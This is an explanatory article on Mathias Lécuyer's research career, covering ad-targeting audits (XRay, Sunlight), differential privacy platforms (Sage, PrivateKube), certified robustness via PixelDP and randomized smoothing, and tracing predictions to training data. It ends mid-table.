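# Mathias Lécuyer: Career and Research

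## Columbia, to 2017: finding out how web services use personal data

Mathias Lécuyer is a computer scientist at the University of British Columbia (UBC) in Vancouver. He builds machine learning systems with provable guarantees, mostly of privacy and of robustness to tampered inputs. By his own account, he earned an engineering degree from École Polytechnique in France in 2011, then a master's in 2012 and a doctorate in 2019 from Columbia University in New York. He then spent two years as a postdoctoral researcher at Microsoft Research in New York. He joined UBC as an assistant professor in the summer of 2021, according to the UBC Department of Computer Science's announcement, *Privacy and security researcher Dr. Mathias Lécuyer new to UBC* (2021). In 2026 he became a Canada CIFAR AI Chair, a post under Canada's national AI strategy, according to the profile *Mathias Lécuyer* by CIFAR, the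 research organisation that appoints the chairs.

Three people supervised Lécuyer's doctorate. Roxana Geambasu, the primary adviser, builds software systems with a focus on security and privacy, and wrote her dissertation on giving users back control over data in the cloud and on phones. Augustin Chaintreau directs the Mobile Social Lab at Columbia and, according to the university, tries to balance the benefits of personal data and social networks against fairness and privacy. Daniel Hsu works on the theory of machine learning. Geambasu's CV dates the PhD from 2013 to 2019, and an older version from when Lécuyer was still enrolled gives the start as fall 2013.

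His first project there dealt with advertising. At the time, Gmail chose ads by the content of a user's emails, but told the user only that an ad came from "emails from your mailbox". Nobody outside the company could look at the code, so Lécuyer and his advisers wanted to work out which emails prompted an ad by watching which ads appeared when the emails changed.

### XRay

This research led to the XRay system, which Lécuyer, Ducoffe and colleagues presented in *XRay* at the USENIX Security conference in 2014. XRay treats a web service as a black box with inputs (emails, products on a wish list, videos watched) and outputs (ads, recommendations). For each real account, it keeps a set of shadow accounts on the same service, each holding a different random subset of the user's inputs. XRay collects the ads shown in each account and looks for the input that best explains which accounts showed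 each ad.

Suppose a user has three emails, one each about a trip, a debt and a yoga class, and XRay spreads them over four shadow accounts. An ad for a credit card appears in two of those accounts.

| Account | Emails it holds | Does the ad appear? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | trip, debt | yes |
| 2 | debt, yoga | yes |
| 3 | trip, yoga | no |
| 4 | debt | no |

The debt email looks like the cause, even though the ad never appeared in account 4, which also holds that email. Such gaps are common because no service shows every ad to every eligible user, so XRay works with probabilities. It starts by assuming that an ad appears with probability 0.7 in an account that holds the email it targets and 0.01 in an account that lacks it. It also assumes that an ad targeting no email appears in any given account with probability 0.1.

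If the debt email is the trigger, the pattern in the table has probability 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.99 × 0.3, or about 0.146. If the trip email is the trigger, the ad had only a 1% chance of appearing in account 2, and the probability of the pattern falls to about 0.002. The probability is the same for the yoga email. An untargeted ad would produce the pattern with probability 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 0.008. If all four explanations start out equally likely, Bayes' rule gives the debt email a probability of about 92%. Four accounts are still very few, and if the ad had appeared only in account 1, the trip email would have been the most likely explanation, at about 60%.

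The starting values of 0.7, 0.01 and 0.1 hardly matter, because XRay replaces them. It makes a prediction for every ad it has collected, re-estimates the three probabilities from those predictions, and repeats until the probabilities settle. This let Lécuyer and colleagues move the same code from Gmail to Amazon and YouTube without tuning it by hand. XRay also uses the same reasoning to compute a second score from how often an ad appears right next to a given email, and averages the two scores.

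### Why a few accounts are enough

The paper's main theoretical result is that the number of accounts needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of inputs, such as emails. Using one account for every possible combination of emails would require over a million accounts for a mailbox of 20 emails.

If each email is placed in each shadow account independently with probability one half, the email that triggers an ad will be in nearly all the accounts where the ad appears. An unrelated email has a 1 in 1,024 chance of being in all of ten such accounts. With 50 unrelated emails, the chance that at least one appears in all ten is about 5%. With 100 emails, one more account showing the ad brings the chance back down to 5%, and each further doubling of the mailbox requires another.

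The theorem also allows for ads that don't appear in some accounts containing the targeted emails and ads that appear in accounts without them. It gives an upper bound of *C* × ln(*N*) on the number of accounts needed for *N* inputs, where the constant *C* depends on the error tolerated and on *r*, the largest number of emails an ad can target in combination. *C* grows like *r*2<sup>*r*</sup>, so going from single emails to combinations of three raises the bound about twelvefold.

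The result also depends on several assumptions about the service. An ad must be more likely to appear in accounts that hold its target than in accounts that don't, by a sufficient margin. These probabilities must be the same for all emails and ads and stay constant over time. What appears in one account must not depend on what appears in another. The proof covers a simpler algorithm, which lists the emails that appear in more than a set share of the accounts shown the ad. For the Bayesian version that XRay uses, Lécuyer and colleagues instead measured how the number of accounts needed grows with the number of emails. On Gmail, it went from 8 to 21 as the number of emails went from 2 to 51, which fits a logarithm well.

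XRay's basic method assumes that accounts showing the same ad have an email in common. This fails in ordinary mailboxes, where people have several emails about the same trip and all of them attract the same ads. In a test on Amazon with 18 products in six categories, XRay found only 30% of the true links. It found 93% after it grouped inputs that the service seemed to treat alike, judging by the ads or recommendations next to them, and placed each group together in the same accounts. The grouping doesn't use the content of an email or video, so it works for any kind of input.

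### The tests and their limits

Lécuyer and colleagues measured XRay's recall, the share of true links between inputs and outputs that it finds, and its precision, the share of the links it reports that are true. Both were roughly 80 to 90% on all three services. In the Gmail test with 20 emails, 193 different ads appeared in the user's account, 121 of them targeted, and XRay identified 109 of those. Recall was above 85% with 16 shadow accounts, and increasing the number to 100 added only 1.9%. Amazon and YouTube were easier, with over 90% on both measures using 8 and 12 accounts respectively.

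The Amazon and YouTube figures deserve more trust than the Gmail ones because those two services explain their recommendations to users, so XRay's results could be checked against those explanations. Gmail had no such reference, so people, mostly members of the project, labelled the ads by hand. As a check, the team bought four ads on obscure keywords such as "Chaldean Poetry" and "Falconry", and XRay matched all four to the right emails. This is reassuring about the mechanism, though an ad for Chaldean poetry is a very easy case.

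In a smaller experiment, the researchers looked for ads tied to sensitive subjects. An ad for "Shamanic healing" over the phone appeared only in accounts with an email about depression, and a car dealer's offer of a $50 gift card for a test drive was linked to an email about debt. Neither ad's text revealed the link. The researchers point out that an insurer could aim one campaign at emails about cancer and another at youth, link each to its own web address, and quote higher premiums to people who arrived through the first. Users would disclose an illness by clicking the ad. The researchers present this as a possibility, not something they observed, and call the experiment anecdotal.

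Lécuyer and his colleagues also describe where XRay could fail. It assumes that a service may use data aggressively but does not resist auditing. A service that did resist could detect and shut down the shadow accounts, which hold overlapping parts of one mailbox and constantly reload pages. An advertiser could make its targeting harder to detect by aiming half of a campaign at one topic and half at another. An advertiser can also interfere unintentionally, if its daily budget runs out during an experiment and the ad disappears from accounts where it should appear. On Facebook, ads might depend on what a user's friends do, which could add noise as strong as the signal. *Web Transparency for Complex Targeting* (Ducoffe, Lécuyer and colleagues, 2015) addresses targeting based on more complicated combinations of inputs.

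### Sunlight

A deeper problem was that XRay gave no measure of confidence in any single finding. The theory guarantees that its answers are right on the whole as the system grows, but an investigator who wants to confront a company over one ad needs to know how likely that one result is to be a fluke. The group, with Hsu now a co-author, rebuilt the method to address this. Lécuyer, Spahn and colleagues presented it as *Sunlight* at the CCS security conference in 2015.

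Sunlight splits the accounts at random into two parts. It searches the first part for hypotheses, using a form of logistic regression that favours explanations with few inputs, and turns each result into a statement such as "this ad targets accounts that contain email A or email B". It then tests each statement on the second part. The split matters because a search through hundreds of emails will turn up one that fits the searched data by chance, and such a coincidence will rarely recur in fresh accounts.

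The test is simple because the experimenters placed the emails themselves and know the odds. Say each email went into each account with probability 0.2, and an ad appears in ten test accounts, all of which contain email A. If the ad had nothing to do with the email, all ten accounts would contain it with probability 0.2<sup>10</sup>, about one in ten million, which is the p-value of the hypothesis. An ad that appears in only three test accounts can't have a p-value below 0.2<sup>3</sup>, or 0.008, even if all three contain the email.

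Because Sunlight tests thousands of ads, even a p-value of 0.008 may be due to chance. If one accepts everything below 0.05, a thousand ads with no targeting will yield around fifty false discoveries. The last step therefore raises the p-values to account for the number of tests. Sunlight can do this with the Holm-Bonferroni method, which keeps the chance of even one false discovery under 5%, or with the milder Benjamini-Yekutieli method, the default, which keeps the expected share of false discoveries under 5%. In a large experiment on web ads, 75% of the hypotheses had p-values under 0.05 before correction, 46% after Benjamini-Yekutieli and 21% after Holm-Bonferroni.

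The correction also reversed the ranking of the algorithms. On one day of Gmail data, XRay's threshold method produced 836 hypotheses with low p-values, compared with 486 for logistic regression. But it made 3,282 guesses in total, compared with 928 for logistic regression, and every extra guess makes the correction harsher. After the strict correction, logistic regression kept 80% more findings than XRay's method.

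On XRay's old Amazon and YouTube data, every link Sunlight reported was correct, while XRay's precision had been 81% and 93%. But Sunlight found only about half of the true links, compared with 78% and 68% for XRay. Lécuyer and colleagues defend this tradeoff by arguing that a false lead wastes an investigator's time. That seems right for the intended use, but it means that Sunlight's failure to find targeting is weak evidence that none took place.

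### What Sunlight found in Gmail

The Gmail study used 119 accounts and more than 300 emails, each written around a keyword or short phrase. It ran for 33 days from October 8, 2014, and ended when Google abruptly shut down the ads under study. By then the team had recorded almost 25 million displays of 19,543 ads. Sunlight classified 2,890 of the ads, or 15%, as targeted.

Some of those ads targeted emails about health, race, religion, sexual orientation or money trouble. A Gmail help page had promised, "We will also not target ads based on sensitive information", and listed those categories. Lécuyer and his co-authors call the cases needles in a haystack, and several sensitive topics, including fatal diseases, drew no targeted ads. A second study, of ads across the wider web, found ads for drug paraphernalia aimed at visitors to marijuana sites. Google's ad network served these ads, although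 Google's advertising policy banned products that facilitate recreational drug use.

Sunlight assigns each email to each account at random, independently of everything else, so no hidden trait of an account can explain a correlation between an email and an ad. A positive correlation therefore means that the email, on average, makes the ad more likely. The same correlation in data from real users would not show this, because their emails reflect their age, income and interests.

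Even so, the causal claim is narrow. It covers artificial accounts and may not apply to real people. It also doesn't establish who did the targeting. An advertiser may have picked the topic, or an algorithm may have learned from past clicks that certain users respond. The researchers also assume that the ads in one account are independent of those in another, though the XRay paper's example of daily ad budgets had already given a reason to doubt this. They recommend a follow-up investigation in all cases.

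The *New York Times* covered XRay in 2014, and Geambasu presented the research at the US Federal Trade Commission in 2015 with a commissioner present. During these years, Lécuyer also worked on Synapse, a system for sharing data between the different databases behind a web application. The New York startup Crowdtap ran Synapse in production for at least two years.

### Differential privacy and adversarial examples

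XRay and Sunlight can show how a company uses personal data, but they cannot limit what the company reveals. Lécuyer addressed that problem within the company's own systems in the second half of his doctorate, which led to the dissertation *Security, Privacy, and Transparency Guarantees for Machine Learning Systems*. In the abstract for a talk, *Security and Privacy Guarantees in Machine Learning with Differential Privacy*, Geambasu names two weaknesses that motivated this work. Models trained on users' data can encode specific personal information along with general trends, and tiny changes to a model's input can change its predictions dramatically.

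Differential privacy (DP) addresses the leak of personal information. It is a property of a randomized computation, one that adds noise somewhere along the way. Take two datasets *d* and *d'* that differ in a single record, say yours. A computation *A* is differentially private if, for every such pair and every set *S* of possible outputs,

P(*A*(*d*) in *S*) ≤ e<sup>ε</sup> P(*A*(*d'*) in *S*) + δ.

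Any outcome of the computation is almost as likely without your record as with it. Epsilon (ε) limits the ratio between the two probabilities. At ε = 0.1 the limit is about 1.11, so if δ is zero, an outcome that had a 10% chance without your record has at most about an 11% chance with it. At ε = 1 the limit is about 2.7. Delta (δ) allows a small additional difference in probability. Smaller values of either number mean stronger protection. The bound holds in both directions because *d* and *d'* can be swapped.

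Counting is the simplest case. One person can change the answer to "how many users are over 60?" by at most one. Adding random noise from a Laplace distribution, with a typical size of 1/ε, is enough to hide that change, and the published count satisfies the inequality with δ = 0. If a million people are in the data, the noise hardly affects the answer.

Under the post-processing property, nobody can weaken the guarantee by working on the output. Someone can round the count, plot it or feed it to another program, and the result is just as private as long as no step goes back to the original data. This is because any outcome of the later step corresponds to some set *S* of outputs of the first one, and the inequality already covers every *S*.

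Repeated use of the data weakens protection. In the simplest accounting, the epsilons and the deltas add up, so ten computations at ε = 0.1 together give ε = 1. A privacy budget is the total privacy loss that the keeper of a dataset will allow. Each computation uses up part of the budget, and once it is gone, the keeper can't run any more computations on the data under the same guarantee.

The other weakness is the adversarial example, an input to which someone has deliberately made small changes so that a model gives a wrong answer. With an image, the attacker changes pixel values by amounts too small for a person to notice, and the model may then mistake one object for another. Researchers usually measure the size of an attack as a distance between the original and altered images, such as the square root of the summed squared changes to the pixels.

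## Columbia, 2017 to 2019: private training and certified robustness

Lécuyer's dissertation begins with the side effects of machine learning, which pushes companies to collect as much data as they can and give many employees access to it. A single break-in can therefore expose a great deal. Adversarial examples can destroy a model's accuracy, and users can't see why a model treats them as it does. Lécuyer argues that practical systems can guarantee a known level of protection if their designers build them on rigorous theory. The dissertation brings together three such systems: Sage for privacy, PixelDP for robustness and the earlier Sunlight for transparency.

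Lécuyer, Spahn and colleagues presented Pyramid, the precursor to Sage, at the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy in 2017. It gives a company's engineers access to only a short window of recent raw data and summarises older records as noisy counts, such as how often a user clicked on ads. Models trained on less than 1% of the raw data performed close to the state of the art, but Pyramid assumes that an attacker has not been watching the models' predictions before breaking in.

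### Sage

Sage, which Lécuyer, Spahn and colleagues (2019) describe in *Privacy Accounting and Quality Control in the Sage Differentially Private ML Platform*, drops that assumption and limits what the models themselves reveal. A company may guard its users' messages, yet train an autocomplete model on them and ship it to every phone. Earlier researchers had found that such models can memorise credit card numbers. They had also demonstrated membership inference, guessing from a model's behaviour whether a given record was in its training data.

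Researchers already knew how to train a single model with differential privacy. But companies train many models and retrain them every day or week, which eventually exhausts the privacy budget. Under the simplest accounting, a company must then stop using the data stream, including data it hasn't collected yet.

Sage instead divides the stream into blocks, for instance one per day, and gives each block its own budget. A model can train on any combination of blocks and uses up only those blocks' budgets. Suppose the limit is ε = 1 and a company trains three models at ε = 0.4 each: A on days 1 to 3, B on days 2 to 4 and C on days 4 to 6.

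| Days | Models that used them | Budget spent | Budget left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| 2 and 3 | A, B | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| 4 | B, C | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| 5 and 6 | C | 0.4 | 0.6 |

Under Sage, the privacy loss for the whole stream is the largest loss of any one block, here 0.8, whereas simple accounting would add the losses of the three models to get 1.2 and rule out the third. Sage's rule works because each record is in only one block, and a model reveals nothing about records in blocks it wasn't trained on. When a block reaches the limit, Sage permanently stops using it. New blocks arrive with a full budget, so training can continue indefinitely if data come in fast enough.

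A deployed model can influence the data collected later. For example, people click on what a recommender shows them, so one record can also affect later blocks. Lécuyer and colleagues prove that the guarantee still holds as long as this influence passes only through differentially private models.

The noise that protects privacy makes models less accurate and their accuracy harder to measure. The researchers tested this on 37 million New York taxi rides, where models predicted the length of each ride, and on 45 million ad impressions from Criteo, where they predicted clicks. Among taxi models that passed ordinary quality checks, 37.9% of those trained with privacy missed their target on fresh data, compared with 5.1% of those trained without it.

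Sage's check takes a noisy measurement of a model's error on test data, then adds the most that the noise could plausibly have hidden and a margin for the limited size of the test set. It accepts the model only if the total meets the target. Otherwise it usually tries again with twice the data or twice the privacy budget. Because of the doubling, the failed attempts together use no more budget than the successful one. When the researchers allowed the check a 5% error rate, only about 0.5% of accepted taxi models missed their target.

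The main experiment simulated a company with new data every hour and new models arriving at random, under a privacy limit of ε = 1 and δ = 10<sup>-6</sup> for the entire stream. Sage could handle 0.7 new models an hour and release them within a day on average. The two older kinds of accounting could support at most one model every two hours, and beyond that rate the average wait rose above three days. Using the privacy budget sparingly also shortened the wait. At 0.7 models an hour, a version of Sage that used all the available budget at once took four times as long to release models on the taxi data and twice as long on Criteo's.

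Sage's privacy guarantee applies to each ride or click separately, rather than to all of a person's data. Somebody who takes the same taxi every morning contributes many records, which together can reveal a habit that no single record would. Sage could use one block per user instead, but then new privacy budget would become available only when new users join, and Lécuyer and colleagues doubt that a mature company would gain them fast enough. The guarantee also depends on developers writing their private training code correctly.

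### PixelDP

PixelDP uses the same mathematics to defend models against adversarial examples. Lécuyer, Atlidakis, Geambasu, Hsu and Suman Jana, all at Columbia, posted the paper, *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Examples with Differential Privacy*, in 2018 and presented it at the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy in 2019.

At the time, most defences against adversarial examples were heuristics that failed once somebody designed a better attack, sometimes only months later. A few defences offered certified robustness, a proof that changing an input by less than a stated amount cannot alter the model's prediction, but they worked only on small networks. Eric Wong and Zico Kolter, who had proposed one of these certified defences, acknowledged that parts of it would be "completely infeasible" on ImageNet, a collection of over a million photos in 1,000 categories.

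PixelDP treats an image as a database and its pixels as the records. If the output is a prediction, differential privacy ensures that a small change to the image barely changes the prediction. The definition still works if "differs in one record" becomes "differs by at most a given distance", so the guarantee holds even if an attacker alters every pixel, as long as the total change is small enough.

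Phan, Thai and colleagues (2020) point out that none of this protects the people in the training data. In *Scalable Differential Privacy with Certified Robustness in Adversarial Learning*, they combine differential privacy for the training data with certified robustness in one model.

A PixelDP network is an ordinary neural network with a layer of random noise near the start. The amount of noise depends on the attack size *L* the designer wants to resist and on the sensitivity Δ of the computation before the noise. Sensitivity is the most that the computation's output can change per unit of change in the image. If the noise is added directly to the pixels, Δ is 1. Laplace noise needs a standard deviation of √2 Δ*L*/ε and gives δ = 0. Gaussian noise needs a standard deviation of √(2 ln(1.25/δ)) Δ*L*/ε.

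Everything after the noise layer is post-processing, so the guarantee holds for the prediction however large and complicated the rest of the network is. This removes the need to analyse the rest of the network, a step that limited earlier certified defences. The only condition is that no connection bypasses the noise layer.

Designers can also put the noise after the network's first layer, but then training tends to scale up that layer's weights until the noise has little effect. PixelDP prevents this by holding the layer's sensitivity fixed. To avoid retraining Google's large Inception network from scratch for ImageNet, the researchers put the noise into an autoencoder, a small separate network that learns to reproduce its own input, placed it in front of Inception, and fine-tuned the combination.

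To make a prediction, PixelDP runs the network many times on the same image with fresh noise each time, averages the scores for each label and picks the label with the highest average. This technique is now known as randomized smoothing.

### From an average score to a certificate

Let *A*(*x*) be the score that one noisy run gives to a label on image *x*, between 0 and 1, and let E stand for the average over the noise. The central result is that for every change α within the attack size,

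E(*A*(*x*)) ≤ e<sup>ε</sup> E(*A*(*x* + α)) + δ.

The proof uses the fact that the average of a score *A*(*x*) between 0 and 1 equals the area under the curve P(*A*(*x*) > *t*) as *t* runs from 0 to 1. For each *t*, the outputs with a score above *t* form a set, so differential privacy limits the probability of that set to e<sup>ε</sup> times the corresponding probability for the altered image, plus δ. Adding up these bounds over all values of *t* gives the inequality.

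The same bound holds with the two images swapped. An attack can therefore lower the top label's average score to no less than (E<sub>top</sub> − δ)/e<sup>ε</sup>, and raise any other label's to no more than e<sup>ε</sup> E<sub>other</sub> + δ. If the first number is still larger than the second for the runner-up, the prediction can't change. Rearranging gives PixelDP's test:

E<sub>top</sub> > e<sup>2ε</sup> E<sub>runner-up</sub> + (1 + e<sup>ε</sup>)δ.

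The factor is e<sup>2ε</sup> because an attack can lower one score and raise the other at the same time. The δ term can shift an average score by at most δ. The test accounts for this shift, so δ adds no chance of failure here, though people often read it as the probability that a privacy guarantee fails.

Suppose a designer adds Laplace noise to the pixels, so that δ = 0, and sets ε = 0.5 for attacks with a 1-norm of 0.1. Pixel values range from 0 to 1, and the 1-norm is the sum of the absolute changes to them, so this attacker could change one value by a tenth of its range. The noise on each value has a standard deviation of about 0.28. For one image, the top label has an average score of 0.75 and the runner-up has 0.20. Since e<sup>2 × 0.5</sup> × 0.20 is about 0.54, which is less than 0.75, the prediction passes. An attack of size 0.1 can't lower the top score below about 0.45 or raise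 the runner-up's above 0.33.

The test would still pass with any ε up to ½ ln(0.75/0.20), or about 0.66. With the noise fixed, ε grows in proportion to the size of the attack, so an ε of 0.66 corresponds to an attack of size 0.1 × 0.66/0.5, or about 0.13. No change with a 1-norm below 0.13 can alter this prediction.

Nobody can compute the averages exactly for a large network, so PixelDP estimates them from a limited number of runs and uses the pessimistic end of each confidence interval. If the scores of 0.75 and 0.20 came from 300 runs with ten possible labels, a standard 95% interval (from Hoeffding's inequality) would extend about 0.10 either way. The top score could then be as low as 0.65 and the runner-up's as high as 0.30, so the certificate would shrink from 0.13 to about 0.08. With 10,000 runs, it would be about 0.12. The certificate therefore holds with high probability, and more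 runs can make the chance of error as small as desired.

An earlier version of the paper claimed that the central bound also held for outputs that can be negative, which matters when a model predicts a number instead of a label. This was wrong, and Lécuyer and colleagues replaced it with a correct version. The image classification results don't depend on that claim.

### What PixelDP achieved

The main measure is certified accuracy, the share of test inputs on which a model is both correct and certified robust to attacks of a stated size. PixelDP reached about 60% on ImageNet and on CIFAR-10, a set of small photos in ten categories, for attacks with a 2-norm (the square root of the summed squares) of up to 0.1. It was the first defence to certify robustness on ImageNet. The noise lowered ordinary accuracy from 77.5% to 68.3% on ImageNet and from 95.5% to 87.0% on CIFAR-10.

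Still, an attack of 0.1 is small, enough to change a hundred pixel values by a hundredth of their range each. A change of one step out of 255 to every value in one of these ImageNet images has a 2-norm of about 2, and nobody would notice it. Adding more noise protects against larger attacks but quickly lowers accuracy. Ordinary accuracy on ImageNet was 57.7% for a network built to withstand attacks of 0.3 and 37.7% for one built for 1.0.

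In practice, the networks resisted attacks beyond what they could certify. Under a strong known attack of size 0.5, the undefended Inception network's accuracy fell to 11%, while the PixelDP version built for attacks of size 0.1 stayed above 60%. The researchers adapted the attack to average over the noise, which makes this a fairly serious test, though a better attack could still lower accuracy further.

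On SVHN, a dataset of house-number images from Google Street View, PixelDP kept 55% accuracy under attacks of size 0.5, compared with 17% for Wong and Kolter's certified defence. These figures also come from running an attack rather than from certificates. I'm cautious about this comparison because Wong and Kolter designed their defence for a different kind of attack, and their largest available model was much smaller than PixelDP's.

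That other kind of attack is measured by the infinity-norm, the largest change to any single pixel value, so the attacker can change every pixel at once. PixelDP is weak against it. At an infinity-norm of 0.03 on SVHN, its accuracy was 22.8%, compared with 32.7% for Wong and Kolter's defence. Its certificates are weaker still, because converting a 2-norm guarantee into an infinity-norm one means dividing it by the square root of the number of pixels. To match an earlier infinity-norm certificate of 0.1 on images of handwritten digits, PixelDP would have needed a 2-norm certificate of 2.8, about ten times what it could achieve.

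PixelDP also does not cover attacks whose visible effect a norm measures poorly. For example, rotating a photo slightly changes many pixel values by large amounts, even though the photo looks much the same.

The defence adds only about 1.5% to training time, but it slows prediction much more. Certifying a prediction typically took 300 runs and 0.42 seconds, 42 times as long as a single run. About 25 runs were enough to pick a label without a certificate, which took three times as long as a normal prediction.

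The certificates may be more useful in applications that can leave hard cases to a person. On CIFAR-10, PixelDP could certify over 60% of its predictions against attacks of size 0.05, and 93.9% of those were correct. Under 2-norm attacks of size up to 1.1, the certified predictions were up to 10 percentage points more accurate than those of the leading heuristic defence, which made a prediction for every image.

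### A tighter certificate

PixelDP's bound was valid but much weaker than it could have been. Bai Li and colleagues proved a stronger one later in 2018, and Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) found the best possible one for Gaussian noise in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*. They credit PixelDP with proposing the technique as a provable defence. Others had averaged over noisy copies before, but without proving a guarantee. Cohen and colleagues chose the name "randomized smoothing" because their analysis no longer involved differential privacy.

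Suppose a network gives label A to a share *p*<sub>A</sub> of noisy copies and the runner-up to a share *p*<sub>B</sub>, under Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ on the pixels. The prediction is then safe from every attack with a 2-norm below

*R* = (σ/2)(Φ<sup>-1</sup>(*p*<sub>A</sub>) − Φ<sup>-1</sup>(*p*<sub>B</sub>)),

where Φ<sup>-1</sup>(*p*) is the point on a standard normal curve with a share *p* of the area to its left. With shares of 0.75 and 0.20, the two terms are 0.67 and −0.84, and *R* is about 0.76σ. PixelDP's Gaussian bound can certify only about 0.22σ from the same shares, even with the most favourable δ.

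The proof is easiest to follow with two labels. An attack of size *d* moves the whole cloud of noisy copies by a distance *d*. The Neyman-Pearson lemma, a classic result in statistics, shows that among all classifiers that give label A to at least a share *p*<sub>A</sub> of the original cloud, one with a flat boundary at right angles to the attack loses the most when the cloud moves. Even this classifier still gives label A to a share Φ(Φ<sup>-1</sup>(*p*<sub>A</sub>) − *d*/σ) of the shifted cloud, where Φ(*x*) is the area under the standard normal curve to the left of *x*. This share is greater than one half if *d* is less than σΦ<sup>-1</sup>(*p*<sub>A</sub>).

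The same argument shows that no one can improve on the formula using the two shares alone, because for any attack larger than the formula's limit, there is a classifier with exactly these shares whose prediction the attack would change. PixelDP's bound is looser than the one from Cohen and colleagues, who use the exact shape of the Gaussian, because it reduces the noise to two numbers, ε and δ, and must then hold for every kind of noise with those values.

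The new certificate replaced the old one because it certifies larger attacks for the same network and noise, without extra computation. On ImageNet, Cohen and colleagues reached 49% certified accuracy at a 2-norm of 0.5 and 37% at 1.0, whereas one PixelDP network had reached 40% at 0.2. The networks differ, so not all of the gain comes from the new bound, but it also gave higher certified accuracy than PixelDP's when Cohen and colleagues applied both to the same network.

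Cohen and colleagues kept much of PixelDP's procedure, including training on noisy images and using confidence intervals. Certification still required a lot of computation. They used 100,000 noisy copies per image, which took 110 seconds for each ImageNet image. Certifying a radius of 4σ with 99.9% confidence would take about 100,000 copies even if the network gave every copy the same label.

*An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022) describes Gaussian noise of equal strength in every direction as still the most common choice. In *Tight Certificates of Adversarial Robustness for Randomly Smoothed Classifiers*, Lee, Yuan and colleagues (2019) had already extended the approach to other kinds of noise and to attackers who change only a few entries of the input, but by any amount. They also used knowledge of the classifier itself, for example that it is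 a decision tree, to certify more than the shares alone allow.

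## Microsoft Research and UBC, from 2019: data influence and privacy budgets

From 2019 to 2021, Lécuyer worked with Siddhartha Sen at Microsoft Research in New York. Cloud systems already make random choices, such as which server handles a request, and Lécuyer and Sen used these choices to estimate how well a different rule would have performed, without having to deploy it. They had begun this work while Lécuyer was at Columbia, with a 2017 paper by Lécuyer, Lockerman and colleagues, *Harvesting Randomness to Optimize Distributed Systems*. *Sayer* (2021) extended the approach to decisions whose outcome also reveals how some of the alternatives would have turned out.

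Lécuyer moved to UBC in summer 2021, after a two-year deferral that the UBC Department of Computer Science attributed to Covid. He joined the Systopia lab, the machine learning, systems, and security and privacy groups, and two wider AI networks at the university, CAIDA and TrustML. He lists Qiaoyue Tang, Saiyue Lyu and Frederick Shpilevskiy as his PhD students, and Bingshan Hu as a postdoctoral researcher he supervises with Danica Sutherland. He continued much of his work on privacy budgets with researchers at Columbia, mainly Geambasu, Asaf Cidon, Kelly Kostopoulou and Pierre Tholoniat, then a PhD student there.

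### Tracing a prediction to its training data

In *Measuring the Effect of Training Data on Deep Learning Predictions via Randomized Experiments* (2022), Lin, Zhang and colleagues looked for the training examples responsible for a given prediction. Lécuyer and Sen were co-authors, and the other authors worked at New York University.

Removing one training example and retraining the model doesn't reveal that example's influence on a prediction when several examples have the same effect. In one experiment, the researchers planted 50 poisoned images among the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, so that the model would mislabel any picture containing a certain mark. The model still gave the wrong answer after they deleted a random half of the training data, so removing any single image would have shown no influence.

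To solve this, they train many models on random subsets of different sizes and measure how much an example changes the prediction on average. Suppose either of two poisoned images, A and B, is enough to cause an error. Removing A from the full dataset changes nothing because B is still there. But in a subset that includes each image with probability *p*, adding A causes the error whenever B is absent, which has probability 1 − *p*. Averaged over all values of *p* from 0 to 1, the marginal effect is 0.5 for A and for B, and 0 for harmless images.

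For each model, the method draws a value of *p*, includes each example with that probability, trains the model and records its score for the prediction in question. It then estimates all the effects together by regressing the scores on variables that represent which examples were included. The variable for an example is 1/*p* if it was included and −1/(1 − *p*) if it was excluded, up to a constant, which gives every value of *p* equal weight. As in Sunlight, the effects are causal because the assignment is random.

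If *p* is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1, every subset size is equally likely, and the average marginal effect equals the Shapley value. The Shapley value is a rule from game theory that divides a team's winnings by what each member adds, averaged over all the teams that member could join. Computing it exactly for *N* examples would require training about 2<sup>*N*</sup> models, and the best earlier approximation required on the order of *N* log log *N*. Lin and colleagues need only about *k* log *N*, where *k* is the number of examples that matter. They use LASSO, a form of regression that sets most coefficients to zero, so they can train fewer models than there are examples. For the Shapley value, their proof also assumes that adding data never lowers the score.

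They tested the method by poisoning data and checking which examples it flagged. In some tests they looked for poisoned groups, such as all the photos from one web address.

| Data | Candidates | Poisoned | Models trained (approx.) | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, trained from scratch | 50,000 images | 50 | 12,500 | 96.9% | 54.4% |
| CIFAR-10, fine-tuned | 50,000 images | 50 | 18,700 | 97.5% | 87.1% |
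| ImageNet, fine-tuned | 5,025 groups of photos | 5 | 740 | 100% | 78.0% |
| Amazon reviews, fine-tuned | 1,000 groups of reviews | 11 | 2,600 | 99.0% | 97.3% |

Precision is high because the method adds a dummy variable for each real example. The dummies play no part in training, so their coefficients show how large an effect can look by chance, and the method flags only examples whose effects clearly exceed that level. As with Sunlight, this strictness means the method misses some cases.

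Training thousands of models takes a lot of computation, though the same models can be used to explain any number of predictions. In the largest tests, the researchers saved time by fine-tuning the full model on each subset instead of training from scratch. The method also assumes that only a few examples matter to a prediction. That is reasonable for poisoned data, but less so for an ordinary prediction, which may depend slightly on thousands of images. For ordinary predictions, there is also no known right answer about which images mattered, though deleting the flagged images lowered the model's score much more than deleting random ones.

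### Sharing out a privacy budget

Sage had given each block of data its own privacy budget, but left open which models should get the budget when several need the same block. *Privacy Budget Scheduling* (Luo, Pan and colleagues, 2021) addressed this with PrivateKube, an extension to Kubernetes, the widely used software that assigns computing jobs to machines. PrivateKube manages privacy budget alongside processors and memory. Unlike a processor, which becomes free again when a job ends, privacy budget can't be reused, so a scheduler that gave all the available budget to waiting jobs would leave none for later ones.

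PrivateKube's scheduler, DPF, therefore releases the budget gradually. The operator chooses a number *N*, and each of the first *N* jobs to request a block unlocks 1/*N* of that block's budget, called a fair share. DPF ranks waiting jobs by the largest fraction of any one block's budget that they request, and serves the jobs with the smallest fraction first. Each job gets its full request or nothing, because a model trained on part of its planned budget may miss its accuracy target.

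Suppose three jobs want data from Monday and Tuesday. The table counts budget in fair shares.

| New job | Its request (Mon, Tue) | Available (Mon, Tue) | Decision | Left (Mon, Tue) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5, 1.5 | 1, 1 | A waits | 1, 1 |
| B | 1, 1 | 2, 2 | B runs, A waits | 1, 1 |
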